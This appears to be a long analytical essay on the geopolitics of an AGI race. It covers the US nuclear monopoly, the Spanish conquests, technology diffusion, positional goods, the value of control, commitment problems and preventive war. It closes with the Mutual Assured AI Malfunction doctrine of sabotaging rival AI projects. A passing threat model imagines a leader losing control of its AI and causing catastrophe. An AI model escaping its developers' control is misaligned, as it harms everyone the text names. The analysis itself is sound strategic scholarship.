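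In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the military advantage he expects from superintelligence "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test on 29 August 1949, but it did not come to dominate the Soviet Union in those four years.

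The United States had very few atomic bombs at first. According to official figures released much later, it had nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947, about 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. Most were roughly as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, and teams of specialists needed days to assemble each one. At the start of 1948, only about 30 aircraft had been modified to carry them. These were propeller-driven B-29s, which would have had to fly from foreign bases and get past increasingly fast Soviet jet fighters.

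In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Hubert Harmon, an air force general, estimated the effects of a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. Assuming that the bombs reached their targets, the committee concluded that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. This supports the doubt, raised in Grace's reading group, that losing a few cities would have defeated a country that had survived the German invasion.

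Its atomic monopoly gave the United States very little power to compel the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union did not accept the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control. Stalin still consolidated communist rule in Eastern Europe, and he blockaded West Berlin in 1948. During the blockade, the United States sent B-29s to Britain, though not the modified kind that could carry atomic bombs, and supplied the city by air until Stalin gave up. The monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but it is hard to know whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

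Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before the US nuclear monopoly ended. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes the mathematician John von Neumann as a strong supporter of preventive war. He was confident that Soviet spies had obtained many details of the bomb, and expected a Soviet nuclear arsenal to make war inevitable.

The government did not take this course. An attack might have failed, and with most of the American wartime army already sent home, the Soviet Union could have responded by occupying Western Europe. Many Americans also thought that starting such a war would be immoral. And the government believed it had more time, because shortly before the Soviet test American intelligence still thought the test would most likely come in 1953. A leader that does not know how long its lead will last may wait too long to use it,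 or strike too early for fear that the lead is nearly over.

This precedent may apply only partly to AGI. The American nuclear monopoly ended just as the arsenal was becoming large, so its failure to produce dominance may be due more to the early shortage of bombs than to the limits of monopolies in general. An AI developer could copy a finished model much faster than the United States could make plutonium. But if it wanted to use the model to build weapons, it would still need factories and time.

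Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation, notes that the first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. He argues that if an intelligence explosion made progress much faster, gaps of this length would let the leader secure a lasting monopoly with far fewer resources and deaths than a US nuclear monopoly would have required. If progress were ten times as fast, a four-year lead would contain 40 years' worth of ordinary progress. That would have taken the United States from the few bombs of 1945 to the missiles and submarines of the 1980s before anyone else had a bomb. But the present gaps in AI are much shorter. At the same speed, a seven-month lead would contain just under six years' worth of progress.

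Shulman notes that the Soviet nuclear test benefited from extensive infiltration of the Manhattan Project, and that Britain's test followed its official participation in the project. The first Soviet bomb closely resembled an American design, but the Soviet Union still needed four years because it had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. A stolen AI model would already work, so the theft would close the gap much faster, provided that the thief had enough chips to run it.

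AI also favours the leader more than the atomic bomb did, because an AI model can help to design its successor and a bomb could not. The US nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a new weapon does not automatically bring dominance, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that could increase its owner's lead by itself.

### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests show that a small force can sometimes overthrow a large empire. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with fewer than 200 men, captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa. The Spaniards' horses, guns and steel weapons gave them a great advantage in battle. Cortés and Pizarro also took rulers hostage, which left their opponents without leadership at critical moments.

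Cortés and Pizarro did not win through technology alone. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. When he returned, he had tens of thousands of allies from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs, and smallpox had killed a large part of the capital's population. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father, the Inca emperor, and Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother.

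The Aztecs and Incas were also in a much worse position than a country losing a race to AGI. They had no comparable weapons, did not know the Spaniards existed until shortly before they arrived, and could not copy centuries of European technology in two years. China or the United States would be watching its rival closely, would have advanced AI of its own, and could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The conquests are therefore weak evidence about what a country could do with a lead of a few months over a rival on the same technological path.

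The use of allies carries over better. A leader does not need to be stronger than all its opponents combined if it can join one side of an existing conflict. A member of Grace's reading group pointed out that the local rebels had wrongly expected to keep a favoured position after the Spanish victory. Countries that helped an AGI leader against a common enemy could make the same mistake.

### Technologies that spread slowly

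Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* compares AI to electricity. Thomas Edison may have won the race to develop electricity, and he became rich, but his descendants did not become rulers, and every developed country has electricity today. The comparison assumes that AI is an ordinary transformative technology, so it can't settle whether AI is one.

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who with Allan Dafoe doubted that AI would quickly bring military dominance, examines how general-purpose technologies affect the balance of power. These technologies, such as electricity and computers, keep improving and have uses throughout the economy. Ding finds that the countries that gained most were those that spread them most widely through their economies, and that inventing them first mattered less.

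In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the chemical industry, but the United States became the stronger economic power. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and to the many American engineers who could use them. In the 1980s, Japan led in important parts of the electronics industry, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding's explanation is that the United States adopted computers faster across the rest of its economy.

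Adoption takes time because companies have to change how they work. At first, many factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The larger gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. A country a year behind in inventing the motor could easily have overtaken the leader during those decades.

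If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months in model quality will matter much less than the number of companies, hospitals and army units that know how to use the models, and the country with the second-best AI could become the stronger power. This is a serious objection to the idea that the first developer's economy would soon outgrow the rest of the world's.

AGI could break the pattern, though, because much of the delay came from a shortage of people with the right skills. An AI that could do any engineer's work could help redesign a factory as soon as the owner bought access. Some delays would remain, because owners would still have to trust the AI, governments would have to permit its use, and somebody would have to build the new machines.

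Ding's cases also concern countries that used a technology throughout their economies. An AI laboratory that uses its best model to improve the next one needs very little diffusion, since the inventor and the user are the same organisation. Slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent an intelligence explosion inside that laboratory, but it would delay the leader in turning the resulting AI into industrial or military strength.

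## Why can control over others not be shared out like profit?

Countries that expect only one of them to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) could agree in advance to share what the winner gets. They can split profit in any proportion, but not control over each other, because A cannot rule B while B rules A. They may still be able to share related things, such as freedom from foreign rule, the right to block decisions or the chance of winning, and these might satisfy a country that never wanted to rule anyone.

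### Rights to income and rights to decide

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes the best-known plan for sharing the profits of AI. A company that adopts the clause promises to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits it earns later. A shorter 2019 paper of the same title defines these as profits that a company could not earn without a breakthrough in AI that transforms the economy. For example, a company that promised half of its annual profits above $1 trillion would owe nothing if it earned $200 billion, and $1 trillion if it earned $3 trillion. Companies would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of earning so much. The promise is cheap at that stage because probably no company will have to pay.

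*Democratising AI* (2023) treats profit sharing as a goal in its own right, meant to keep the gap between leading and lagging nations from widening, help people who lose their jobs to automation, and compensate those whose work went into the training data. A company could do all this without consulting the recipients. Even after donating $1 trillion, it would still decide what its AI does, who may use it and whether to help its government build weapons.

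A share usually combines a right to part of a company's profit with a vote, but companies can also sell shares without votes, as Google's parent company, Alphabet, does. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but has about 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each.

OpenAI separated income from control when it reorganised in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors have to consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit that had controlled the business, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. But the Foundation appoints the board, so the owners of about three-quarters of the shares do not choose the directors. Later investment will have changed the percentages, but selling new shares need not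 change who appoints the board.

The reorganisation also removed OpenAI's limits on investors' returns. Previously, the earliest investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the limits would have gone to the non-profit. OpenAI therefore changed who would receive an enormous profit, while the non-profit formally remained in charge.

Formal control can be weaker than it looks. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days after almost all the employees threatened to leave. Directors need employees to carry out their decisions and courts to enforce their rights, whereas the holder of a decisive strategic advantage would not need a court to impose its decisions on other countries.

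Suppose A's leading company wins the race and has given B a tenth of its shares, without voting rights. B receives a tenth of the dividends, but its loss from being ruled (*L*) is as large as before. Voting rights would help B only a little more, because the company has to obey A's government, which could also cancel the shares. This is why Sutskever and Brockman could offer to give up equity in OpenAI in 2017 and still refuse to let Musk control AGI.

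### One party's power is another's subjection

Ugo Pagano, an economist at the University of Siena, explains the difference between income and power by asking what happens to everyone else when one person consumes a good. Pagano, in *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, uses the example of Robinson Crusoe. While Robinson is alone on his island, he can eat and build a shelter, but he cannot have power. When Friday arrives, there are several possibilities:

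| Kind of good | Robinson | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | + | + |
| Private good that Robinson consumes | + | 0 |
| Positional good that Robinson enjoys | + | − |
| Public bad | − | − |

Pagano defines a pure positional good as one that the other person consumes in the same amount, but with the opposite sign. Robinson's power over Friday is such a good, because Friday has to undergo it. By contrast, if Robinson builds a lighthouse, both men can see its light, and if he eats a fish, Friday gets none of that fish but is otherwise unaffected.

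Two countries can split a profit of 100 into 50 and 50, but equal shares of control cancel out. If A's control over B counts as +50 for A, it counts as −50 for B, and the two positions are equal only when both are zero. The countries could also give each other partial control, for example by letting A set B's energy policy and B set A's. Each would then have some power over the other, and neither would dominate.

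Fred Hirsch, the economist who introduced the term "positional good" in 1976, also applied it to naturally scarce things, such as unspoilt countryside. Pagano leaves these out because people can share them equally. Two families can take turns on a small beach, and each may enjoy it more when the other is away, whereas a ruler needs somebody to rule. By this test, many of the scarce things in an AI race are ordinary private goods, because countries can divide chips, electricity and even copies of a model.

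National security can be both a public good and a positional one. Weapons that make a country safer benefit all its citizens, but they may make a rival country less safe. If country A came to dominate country B, A's citizens could share the benefits, and A might extend some of them to its allies.

Two racers can also share control over somebody else. In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal divided the newly discovered lands outside Europe along a line in the Atlantic. In Pagano's terms, each had a plus and the peoples of those lands had the minuses. The United States and China could similarly agree to dominate different regions. This would be bad for the countries in those regions, and it would not settle whether either power could later dominate the other.

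### Why positional goods attract too much effort

Suppose country A can build a new weapon that costs 6, benefits A by 10 and harms country B by 10. A builds it for a net gain of 4, although the two countries together lose 6. If B then builds the same weapon, neither has an advantage and each has spent 6.

Pagano's general rule is that producing more of a positional good is efficient only while the benefit to one side, minus the harm to the other, is greater than the cost. People produce too much because no market makes them pay for the harm. With public goods, they produce too little. For example, a country that ignores the benefits to its neighbours will spend too little on stopping an epidemic.

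The Tuscan town of San Gimignano shows how wasteful such rivalry can be. Its leading families built about 80 towers in the Middle Ages, mainly to display their power and wealth. According to Vatiero, in *The Institutional Microeconomics of Positional Goods*, they could have saved money by building the towers against one another and sharing walls. Instead they left gaps the width of a brick, and Vatiero thinks they did this to keep towers too expensive for poorer families.

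Competition for position can also lead people to give up safety. Pagano and Vatiero (2018), in *Positional goods and legal orderings*, describe two workers choosing between a safe job and a dangerous one. Suppose the safe job pays 10. The dangerous one pays 12, but the danger is as bad as losing 4, so it is worth only 8 and both workers choose safety. Now suppose that each also gains 3 from earning more than the other and loses 3 from earning less. A worker who takes the dangerous job alone gets 11 and leaves the other with 7. If both take it, neither earns more than the other, and each gets 8. AI developers who cut safety testing to get ahead could likewise end up less safe without any of them getting ahead.

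The comparison with towers exaggerates the waste in an AI race, because AI research also produces useful things such as software and medicines. Some of the effort would be worthwhile even if nobody cared about being ahead.

### Could money compensate the ruled?

If the ruler gained exactly as much from control as the ruled lost, no payment could make both better off. Drissen, in *A Losing Game*, argues that gains and losses in positional competition are rarely equal. One side may gain 5 while the other loses 1 or 10. Drissen accepts that pure power is arguably zero-sum, but points out that people always hold power through something concrete, such as an office that lets them dismiss others. She therefore prefers to call these competitions "win-lose", meaning that one side gains only by making the other lose, but the total value can rise or fall.

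This makes some bargains possible. Suppose A has won and values ruling B at 20 (its *K*), while B would count being ruled as a loss of 100. B could pay A 50 to be left alone, and both would be better off than if A ruled. If A instead valued ruling at 100 and B counted it as a loss of 20, A could rule B and pay it 50 in compensation.

States have paid to keep their self-government, and have been paid to give it up. The Republic of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, paid the Ottoman sultan a yearly tribute for centuries and kept its own government. Scotland received about £398,000 when it gave up its parliament in the union with England in 1707, and part of that went to investors who had lost money in a failed Scottish colony. But money was only part of the compensation, since Scotland also received seats in the new British parliament, and many Scots opposed the union anyway.

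A winner with a decisive strategic advantage would have less reason to accept tribute from a rival instead of ruling it. If B offers 50 to stay free, A might be able to rule B and take the 50 as well. B can buy its freedom only if A would get more from a free B than from a conquered one, perhaps because free people work better or because occupation is expensive. AGI could weaken both reasons if machines did the work and the policing.

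Money is poor compensation for being ruled, because its value depends largely on people's freedom to choose how to spend it, and a ruler can restrict what they may buy, read or say. The advocates of racing whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe fear a permanent end to free elections. Many of them would probably not accept any sum in exchange, even if they trusted the winner to keep paying.

### Do people want control for its own sake?

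A country might want control only because it brings income. In that case *K* would be part of the money prize (*M*), and rivals could share it by sharing the income. Laboratory experiments suggest that many people also value control for other reasons.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value making a decision themselves. Participants played in pairs of one "principal" and one "agent". Each chose a risky project and how much effort to put into it. More effort raised the chance of success but cost more. The principal also set a minimum effort for the agent. If the agent's effort met the minimum, the agent's decision counted, and otherwise the principal's did. The minimum therefore showed the level of agent effort at which the principal no longer cared who decided.

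The researchers then turned the principal's own decision and the minimum acceptable decision by the agent into two lotteries, without telling the participants where the lotteries came from. They asked each participant for the smallest certain payment they would accept instead of each lottery. If participants cared only about the payoffs, the two amounts would be the same.

*On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) reports a repeat of the experiment in France and Japan and gives an example. If a principal makes the decision herself, she has a 50% chance of 195 points and otherwise gets 75. The least she would accept from the agent is a 40% chance of 190 points and otherwise 100, so she is indifferent between deciding and delegating on those terms. When she sees the two options as plain lotteries, she values the first at 140 points and the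 second at 160. Making the decision herself must therefore have been worth an extra 20 points to her.

In the original Swiss experiment, control was worth 27 points on average. Ferreira and colleagues found averages of 19 to 42 points, or 13–25% of the value of the lotteries. For the French participants, 100 points were worth €2.50.

The study also tested why people wanted control. In one version a computer program replaced the agent, so the principal could not have power over another person or be subject to theirs. Participants still valued control at about 37 points in France and 41 in Japan. In another version the program made decisions on behalf of a person who had no say, so the principal could affect somebody else's earnings. The value of control rose by 6 points in France and fell by 9 in Japan, but neither change was statistically significant at the 5% level. Participants apparently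 wanted to carry out their own decisions, and power over another person added little.

Other experiments have produced conflicting evidence about why people value control. *Decision Rights* (Neri and Rommeswinkel) found that most participants valued control because they disliked interference by others, a motive that Ferreira and colleagues did not find. *Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman) found that a substantial fraction of participants would give up money for power over other people, even when it brought them no other benefit. *Who Wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz) found a preference for power in general-population samples from six countries, although it varied widely from person to person.

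Together, the experiments show that people often want to make their own decisions, but only some enjoy deciding for others. This matters for a deal between rivals because two countries can both govern themselves.

#### The price of controlling a company

Markets provide evidence with much larger stakes. In *Private Benefits of Control* (2004), Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales studied 393 sales of controlling blocks of shares in 39 countries, comparing the price per share that the buyer paid with the market price just after the announcement. Ordinary shares gave the same right to dividends, so the difference indicated what control was worth. For example, a buyer who pays $12 a share for 40% of a company, when its other shares trade at $10, has paid a premium equal to 8% of the company's value.

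The premium averaged 14%, ranging from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil, and was only about 1% in the United States. A controlling owner can enjoy being in charge, but can also take money from the other shareholders, for instance by making the company buy overpriced goods from one of the owner's other businesses. Dyck and Zingales found lower premiums in countries with more newspaper readers, better tax enforcement and more competition. All three make it harder to take money secretly, but should have little effect on the pleasure of being in charge. Much of the premium is therefore probably hidden income, which makes the study weaker evidence than the experiments for the claim that people value control for its own sake.

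Control may become more valuable when nobody can stop the controller from taking what it wants. A country with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) would be in that position towards everyone else. It could share its profits one year and take them back the next, so an agreement to share income may be worth little unless it also limits that country's control.

#### Are states like these people?

None of this evidence measures how much a government would value ruling another country. The experiments involved small sums, and the French and Japanese ones used only students. Political leaders may care more about power than the average participant does, because people who want power are more likely to seek office. Plutarch reports that Julius Caesar said he would rather be the first man in a poor village than the second in Rome. But a modern leader usually has to persuade colleagues and voters who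 would bear much of the burden of dominating others and get little of the pleasure.

Governments also make many decisions in groups. In laboratory experiments, teams that reach decisions smoothly value control much less than individuals do, while teams that quarrel value it highly. The evidence makes it plausible that some leaders have a *K* that money could not replace, but does not show how large that *K* is or how many leaders have one.

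### What could rivals share instead?

If A wants to control B only to obtain its minerals or markets, B can offer them by treaty. Japan tried to secure raw materials by conquest before and during the Second World War, but it became far richer after its defeat by buying them. Trade can replace control only if the supply is reliable, however. In 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil, which helped convince Japanese leaders that they had to seize oil fields in South-East Asia. A treaty also would not satisfy a leader who, like Caesar, wants to be first.

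The political scientist James Fearon doubts that many disputes between states are truly indivisible. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, quotes his view that most issues are complex enough for states to compromise by adding side payments or linking one issue to another. Others think the way leaders talk can make compromise harder. Stacie Goddard, whom Powell also quotes, argues that a territory comes to seem indivisible because of how the parties justify their claims to it. When Bessent says that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled ahead, he leaves little room for a side payment.

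#### Self-rule and mutual vetoes

Pagano and Vatiero use a scheme from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who paired each legal advantage with a disadvantage for somebody else. If A has a *power* over B, A can change B's legal position against B's will, and B is under a *liability*. If A has an *immunity* against B, B cannot change A's legal position, and B is under a *disability*. Two countries can both be free from foreign rule because each can have an immunity against the other, though each then also has a disability.

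Pagano and Vatiero treat immunities as positional too, because one party's immunity requires another's disability. If A and B each have one immunity and one disability, the pluses and minuses again add up to zero, but their values do not. If each country has a *K* of 20 and an *L* of 100, each gives up the chance of gaining 20 and is protected from losing 100. Second-strike forces already provide some of this protection without a legal agreement, since two countries can both have the ability to retaliate.

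Countries can also share a veto. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block a resolution but cannot pass one alone. The members of a joint AGI project might give one another a similar veto over how they use the system. But Pagano and Vatiero warn that legal limits on power have drawbacks. Somebody has to enforce them, and an enforcer strong enough to restrain both A and B would have power over both.

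#### Could they draw lots?

Powell argues that even when two states cannot divide a prize, they can divide the chance of getting it. Suppose A and B both want a territory worth 100 that only one of them can have. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning, and the war destroys a fifth of the territory's value. A can expect 48 from the war and B 32. If they instead hold a lottery that gives A the same 60% chance, A can expect 60 and B 40. Both do better with the lottery because it destroys nothing, and this holds as long as war would destroy some of the territory's value, however little.

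Rivals in an AGI race could similarly draw lots for the right to build it, which would save the cost of racing and let the winner develop the system more carefully. But a lottery for control over each other may still be a bad deal. Suppose A and B have equal chances, the money prize is 10, and each again has a *K* of 20 and an *L* of 100. The winner gets 30 and the loser gets −100, so each can expect −35 on average. If they split the money and leave each other free, each gets 5. Both would prefer the lottery only if they valued ruling more than they feared being ruled.

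Even a lottery that both sides prefer to racing needs somebody to enforce the result. Powell compares such a lottery to arbitration, which saves two companies the cost of going to court, but only if the loser cannot reject the decision and sue anyway. Countries have no court above them to enforce the result. The country that lost the draw would have to stop its own AI projects and let its rival gain the power to rule it, so it would have a strong reason to break the agreement while it still could.

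## Why would rivals distrust a winner's promise, and what might they do first?

Suppose country A offers country B a fifth of its future profits from AGI, and a guarantee of self-government, if B stops racing. B may believe A's leaders are sincere and still refuse, because if A gains a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), nobody will be able to make it keep its word, and its later leaders may not want to keep it. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise fails to persuade because the promiser will later be able to break it and will want to. B may decide it is safer to act while it still can, by racing harder, sabotaging A's AI project or even going to war.

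### Nobody can enforce a promise by the strongest party

The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and sign enforceable contracts will agree on whatever produces the most value, and then divide it. Applied to politics, it suggests that even a selfish ruler should choose the policies that make the country richest and take a share of the gains. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2002) explains why rulers often do not. People rely on the state to enforce most contracts, so nobody can enforce a contract between the citizens and whoever controls the state.

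A ruler cannot credibly promise never to use power against the citizens, but neither can the citizens credibly promise to keep paying a pension to a ruler who gives up power, because a former ruler has no way to collect it. Similarly, the winner of an AGI race could hand its best systems to an international body in return for yearly payments, but the others could then stop paying. Even a winner that preferred money to ruling might therefore keep its power.

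Acemoglu allows that reputation can partly replace enforcement. Citizens who expect a ruler to seize everything will work and invest less, so the ruler may keep a promise to protect future income. Suppose a ruler and the citizens split an output of 1 equally every year, and the citizens will stop producing for good if the ruler ever takes it all. The ruler values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. Keeping the agreement is worth 5 to the ruler, and breaking it is worth only 1. But if output jumps to 20 for one year, keeping the agreement that year is worth 14.5 and breaking it is worth 20.

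A sudden windfall from AGI could create such a temptation. If output stayed at 20, the agreement would again be worth keeping, but only while the winner needed other people's work. A winner whose machines did the work would lose little if the citizens refused to cooperate, and a winner with a DSA would have no other punishment to fear.

Powerful countries keep many promises to weak ones, out of principle or habit, or because their own courts require it. But B has to consider how much it would lose if A broke its promise. In the earlier example, the money prize was 10 and being ruled was a loss of 100. If A promised B half of the money, a 5% chance that A would rule B anyway would cancel the benefit.

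Laboratory evidence suggests that the ability to make binding promises matters. Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, compared how players did with more or fewer opportunities to commit themselves. Players as a whole did better with more opportunities, even when some had more than others or when they had to redistribute power to use them. They cooperated more than the researchers' model predicted when they had few opportunities, and less when they had many. Only large improvements in the ability to commit had a significant effect.

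If governments behave like these players, rivals may cooperate somewhat more than the pure theory implies, but a small step such as a non-binding declaration may achieve little. However, the players did not risk permanent subjection, so the experiment is better evidence that commitment matters than of how much it matters.

### How a shift in power can make attack rational

Because war is destructive, two countries could always do better by settling a dispute peacefully, as Powell's lottery showed. In 1995 James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers was that a country growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Powell showed that several kinds of war share this cause. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts far and fast enough.

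Suppose A and B divide a pie worth 1 every year, and each values next year's pie at 90% of this year's, so all the pies together are worth 10 today. A war would settle the division for good and reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 a year. A is about to become stronger, so its chance of winning a war is 50% this year but 90% from next year on.

If B fights now, it can expect half the pie each year minus a cost of 0.1, or 0.4 a year, which is worth 4 in total. To prevent the war, A has to offer B at least that much. A can give B the whole of this year's pie, worth 1. But from next year A could get 0.8 a year by fighting, worth 8 of the total of 10, so B won't believe A's promise to accept less. That leaves at most 2 for B, worth 1.8 today. The most A can credibly offer is therefore 2.8, which is less than the 4 B expects from fighting, so B fights.

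B might get less than 2.8 by waiting. If A makes all the offers once it is strong, it will leave B with no more than B could then get by fighting. That would be nothing, because a 10% chance of winning a yearly pie of 1 is worth 0.1 a year, and B would lose the same amount by fighting. Waiting would therefore be worth only 1, which is this year's pie.

If war is more destructive, reducing each side's payoff by 0.45 a year, attacking now is worth only 0.5 to B. A can match that by giving B half of this year's pie, so B waits even if it expects to get nothing later.

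The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose war again takes 0.1 a year from each side, but A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 90% in eight yearly steps of five percentage points. Fighting is worth 4 to B in the first year and 3.5 in the second. If A gives B 0.85 of the first year's pie, B loses nothing by waiting, because 0.85 plus 90% of 3.5 is 4, the same as B would get by fighting now. A can then offer slightly less each year. Spreading the change in power over eight years can therefore prevent a war that would happen if it took only one. This means an intelligence explosion would be more likely to provoke an attack than steady progress towards the same result.

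Powell also derives a rule for countries that care about the future almost as much as the present. Let *d* be the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy, and Δ the increase in the other side's chance of winning. The declining country fights if Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If Δ is 0.4, it would fight a war that destroyed a quarter of the prize, because 0.4 × 0.75 is 0.3, which is greater than 0.25, but not one that destroyed a third. Even if it faced a shift from certain victory to certain defeat, it would not fight a war that destroyed more than half of the prize.

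The losses from a nuclear war between the United States and China would surely exceed that limit, while those from secretly damaging a rival's AI project might be very small. The rule therefore suggests that a country falling behind would choose sabotage over open war. But sabotage would achieve less than the war in the model, because the rival could rebuild. It might also lead to the larger war that both sides wanted to avoid. The rule also treats subjection and destruction as equally bad. A government that thought subjection worse might accept a more destructive war.

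Better information would not remove the motive to attack. Kreps, in her own chapter of the RAND and Perry World House collection, argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Such a race could prevent wars caused by misjudgement, but in the example A and B know each other's chances exactly and still fight. Powell's historical case is Britain in 1939, where the more the government learned about Hitler's aims, the more certain it became that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Similarly, a government that got a clear view of a rival's laboratory might learn that it had less time than it thought.

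Power can also shift because one side lets the other strike first. Suppose each country would win 60% of the time if it attacked first and 40% if it waited, and a war would destroy 10% of the prize. Each can expect 54% of the prize by attacking first, and no division gives both that much. So neither can safely wait, even if neither is growing stronger. A cyberattack that worked only against an unprepared rival could create the same pressure between two AI projects.

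### Could payments keep the peace?

*Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013) shows that countries that know each other's strength can still avoid war when they cannot bind themselves to keep promises, provided that they can pay each other enough. A threatened country does not have to trust promises about distant years if it receives enough today. In the example, A could believably offer B 2.8, but B needed 4. If A could hand over another 1.2 at once, from savings or a loan, B would have no reason to fight.

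A might be unable to make such a payment before the race ends, because most of the wealth from AGI would arrive afterward. A could try to borrow against that future wealth, but lenders would have the same problem as B. They cannot force a sovereign state to repay, least of all one with a DSA.

A could instead give B chips or a copy of its best model. This can work if each transfer changes the balance of power only a little. Baliga and Sjöström describe Fearon's finding that countries can keep making concessions peacefully in that case, but may fight if one concession causes a sudden jump in power. Powell's example is land that includes a strategic mountain pass. An AI model that could automate AI research might cause a similar jump. A could give B a slightly weaker model without much danger, but the next one might let B overtake A.

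Even a peaceful outcome can be bad for the weaker side. In one version of Baliga and Sjöström's model, an aggressor demands a little more each year and always leaves its victim just enough that fighting would be no better. If the victim values each year at 90% of the one before, and a war would harm it as much as losing a whole year's prize, the aggressor gains one percentage point a year. An aggressor that starts with half of the prize would then own all of it after 50 years, without a war.

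The argument for payments also assumes that each side knows what the other would do. In a second model, a poor country arms itself and demands payment from a rich one, which does not know whether the threat is a bluff. The rich country sometimes refuses, and if the poor country was not bluffing, the two go to war. Governments in an AGI race would have similar doubts. Laboratories keep their unreleased models secret, and a country whose data centres are threatened may not know whether its rival would attack them.

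### Would a country that was falling behind attack?

A preventive attack is an attack made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The RAND researcher Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers it the most relevant way the AGI race could lead to conflict. The attack could involve missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage or threats against researchers. A country that already had AGI might also attack to stop others from catching up.

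*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that if the United States gets powerful AI well before anyone else, its adversaries might be tempted into preventive conflict. As remedies, it proposes limits that the United States could place on its own AI systems and institutions.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In its nuclear model, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where π is the chance that the strike succeeds, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the immediate loss from attacking. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must exceed 102 when π is 0.5 and 910 when π is 0.1. A reliable second-strike force keeps π close to zero, so both sides can safely wait.

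In the paper's model of the AGI race, waiting is unsafe because the winner either keeps control of its AI and dominates the loser completely, or loses control and causes a catastrophe that also harms the loser. This conclusion depends on the assumption that AGI brings complete domination.

Fearon rejects that assumption because he expects nuclear retaliation to remain possible whoever builds AGI first. In his chapter of the same collection, he concludes that neither an all-out race nor preventive attacks are justified. In terms of Powell's rule, he thinks the shift in power would be too small. But leaders act on the shift they expect. Mueller therefore advises the United States not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces while it leads the race and its rival feels insecure. He admits that companies looking for investors have good reason to exaggerate, and that they have more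 influence than the government over how people see AGI.

Mueller also doubts that China would want to attack. Its leaders might prefer to let the Americans build AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. A country with that plan would send spies rather than saboteurs, because an attack would destroy what it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private laboratory.

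Governments have more often attacked the weapons programmes of weaker states than those of major powers. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme. By contrast, Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union was never adopted, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not act. This fits Powell's rule, since a war with a major power would destroy much more. It also suggests that large attacks on American or Chinese data centres are less likely than small ones that the attacker can deny.

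### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of preventive attack could be a source of stability. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that makes a bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, so no state should think a bid worthwhile. Rivals would have reason to act because the leader could dominate them if it kept control of its AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control.

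Rivals could start with spying and covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper considers physical attacks probably unnecessary. It also says MAIM already describes the situation between the major AI powers, because sabotaging a large AI project is easier than protecting one.

MAIM would avoid the commitment problem because A and B would not have to trust each other's promises about what they would do after winning. Each would only need to believe that the other could detect and stop a bid for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer such deterrence to racing. Mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas in a race each side speeds up while trying to slow the other down.

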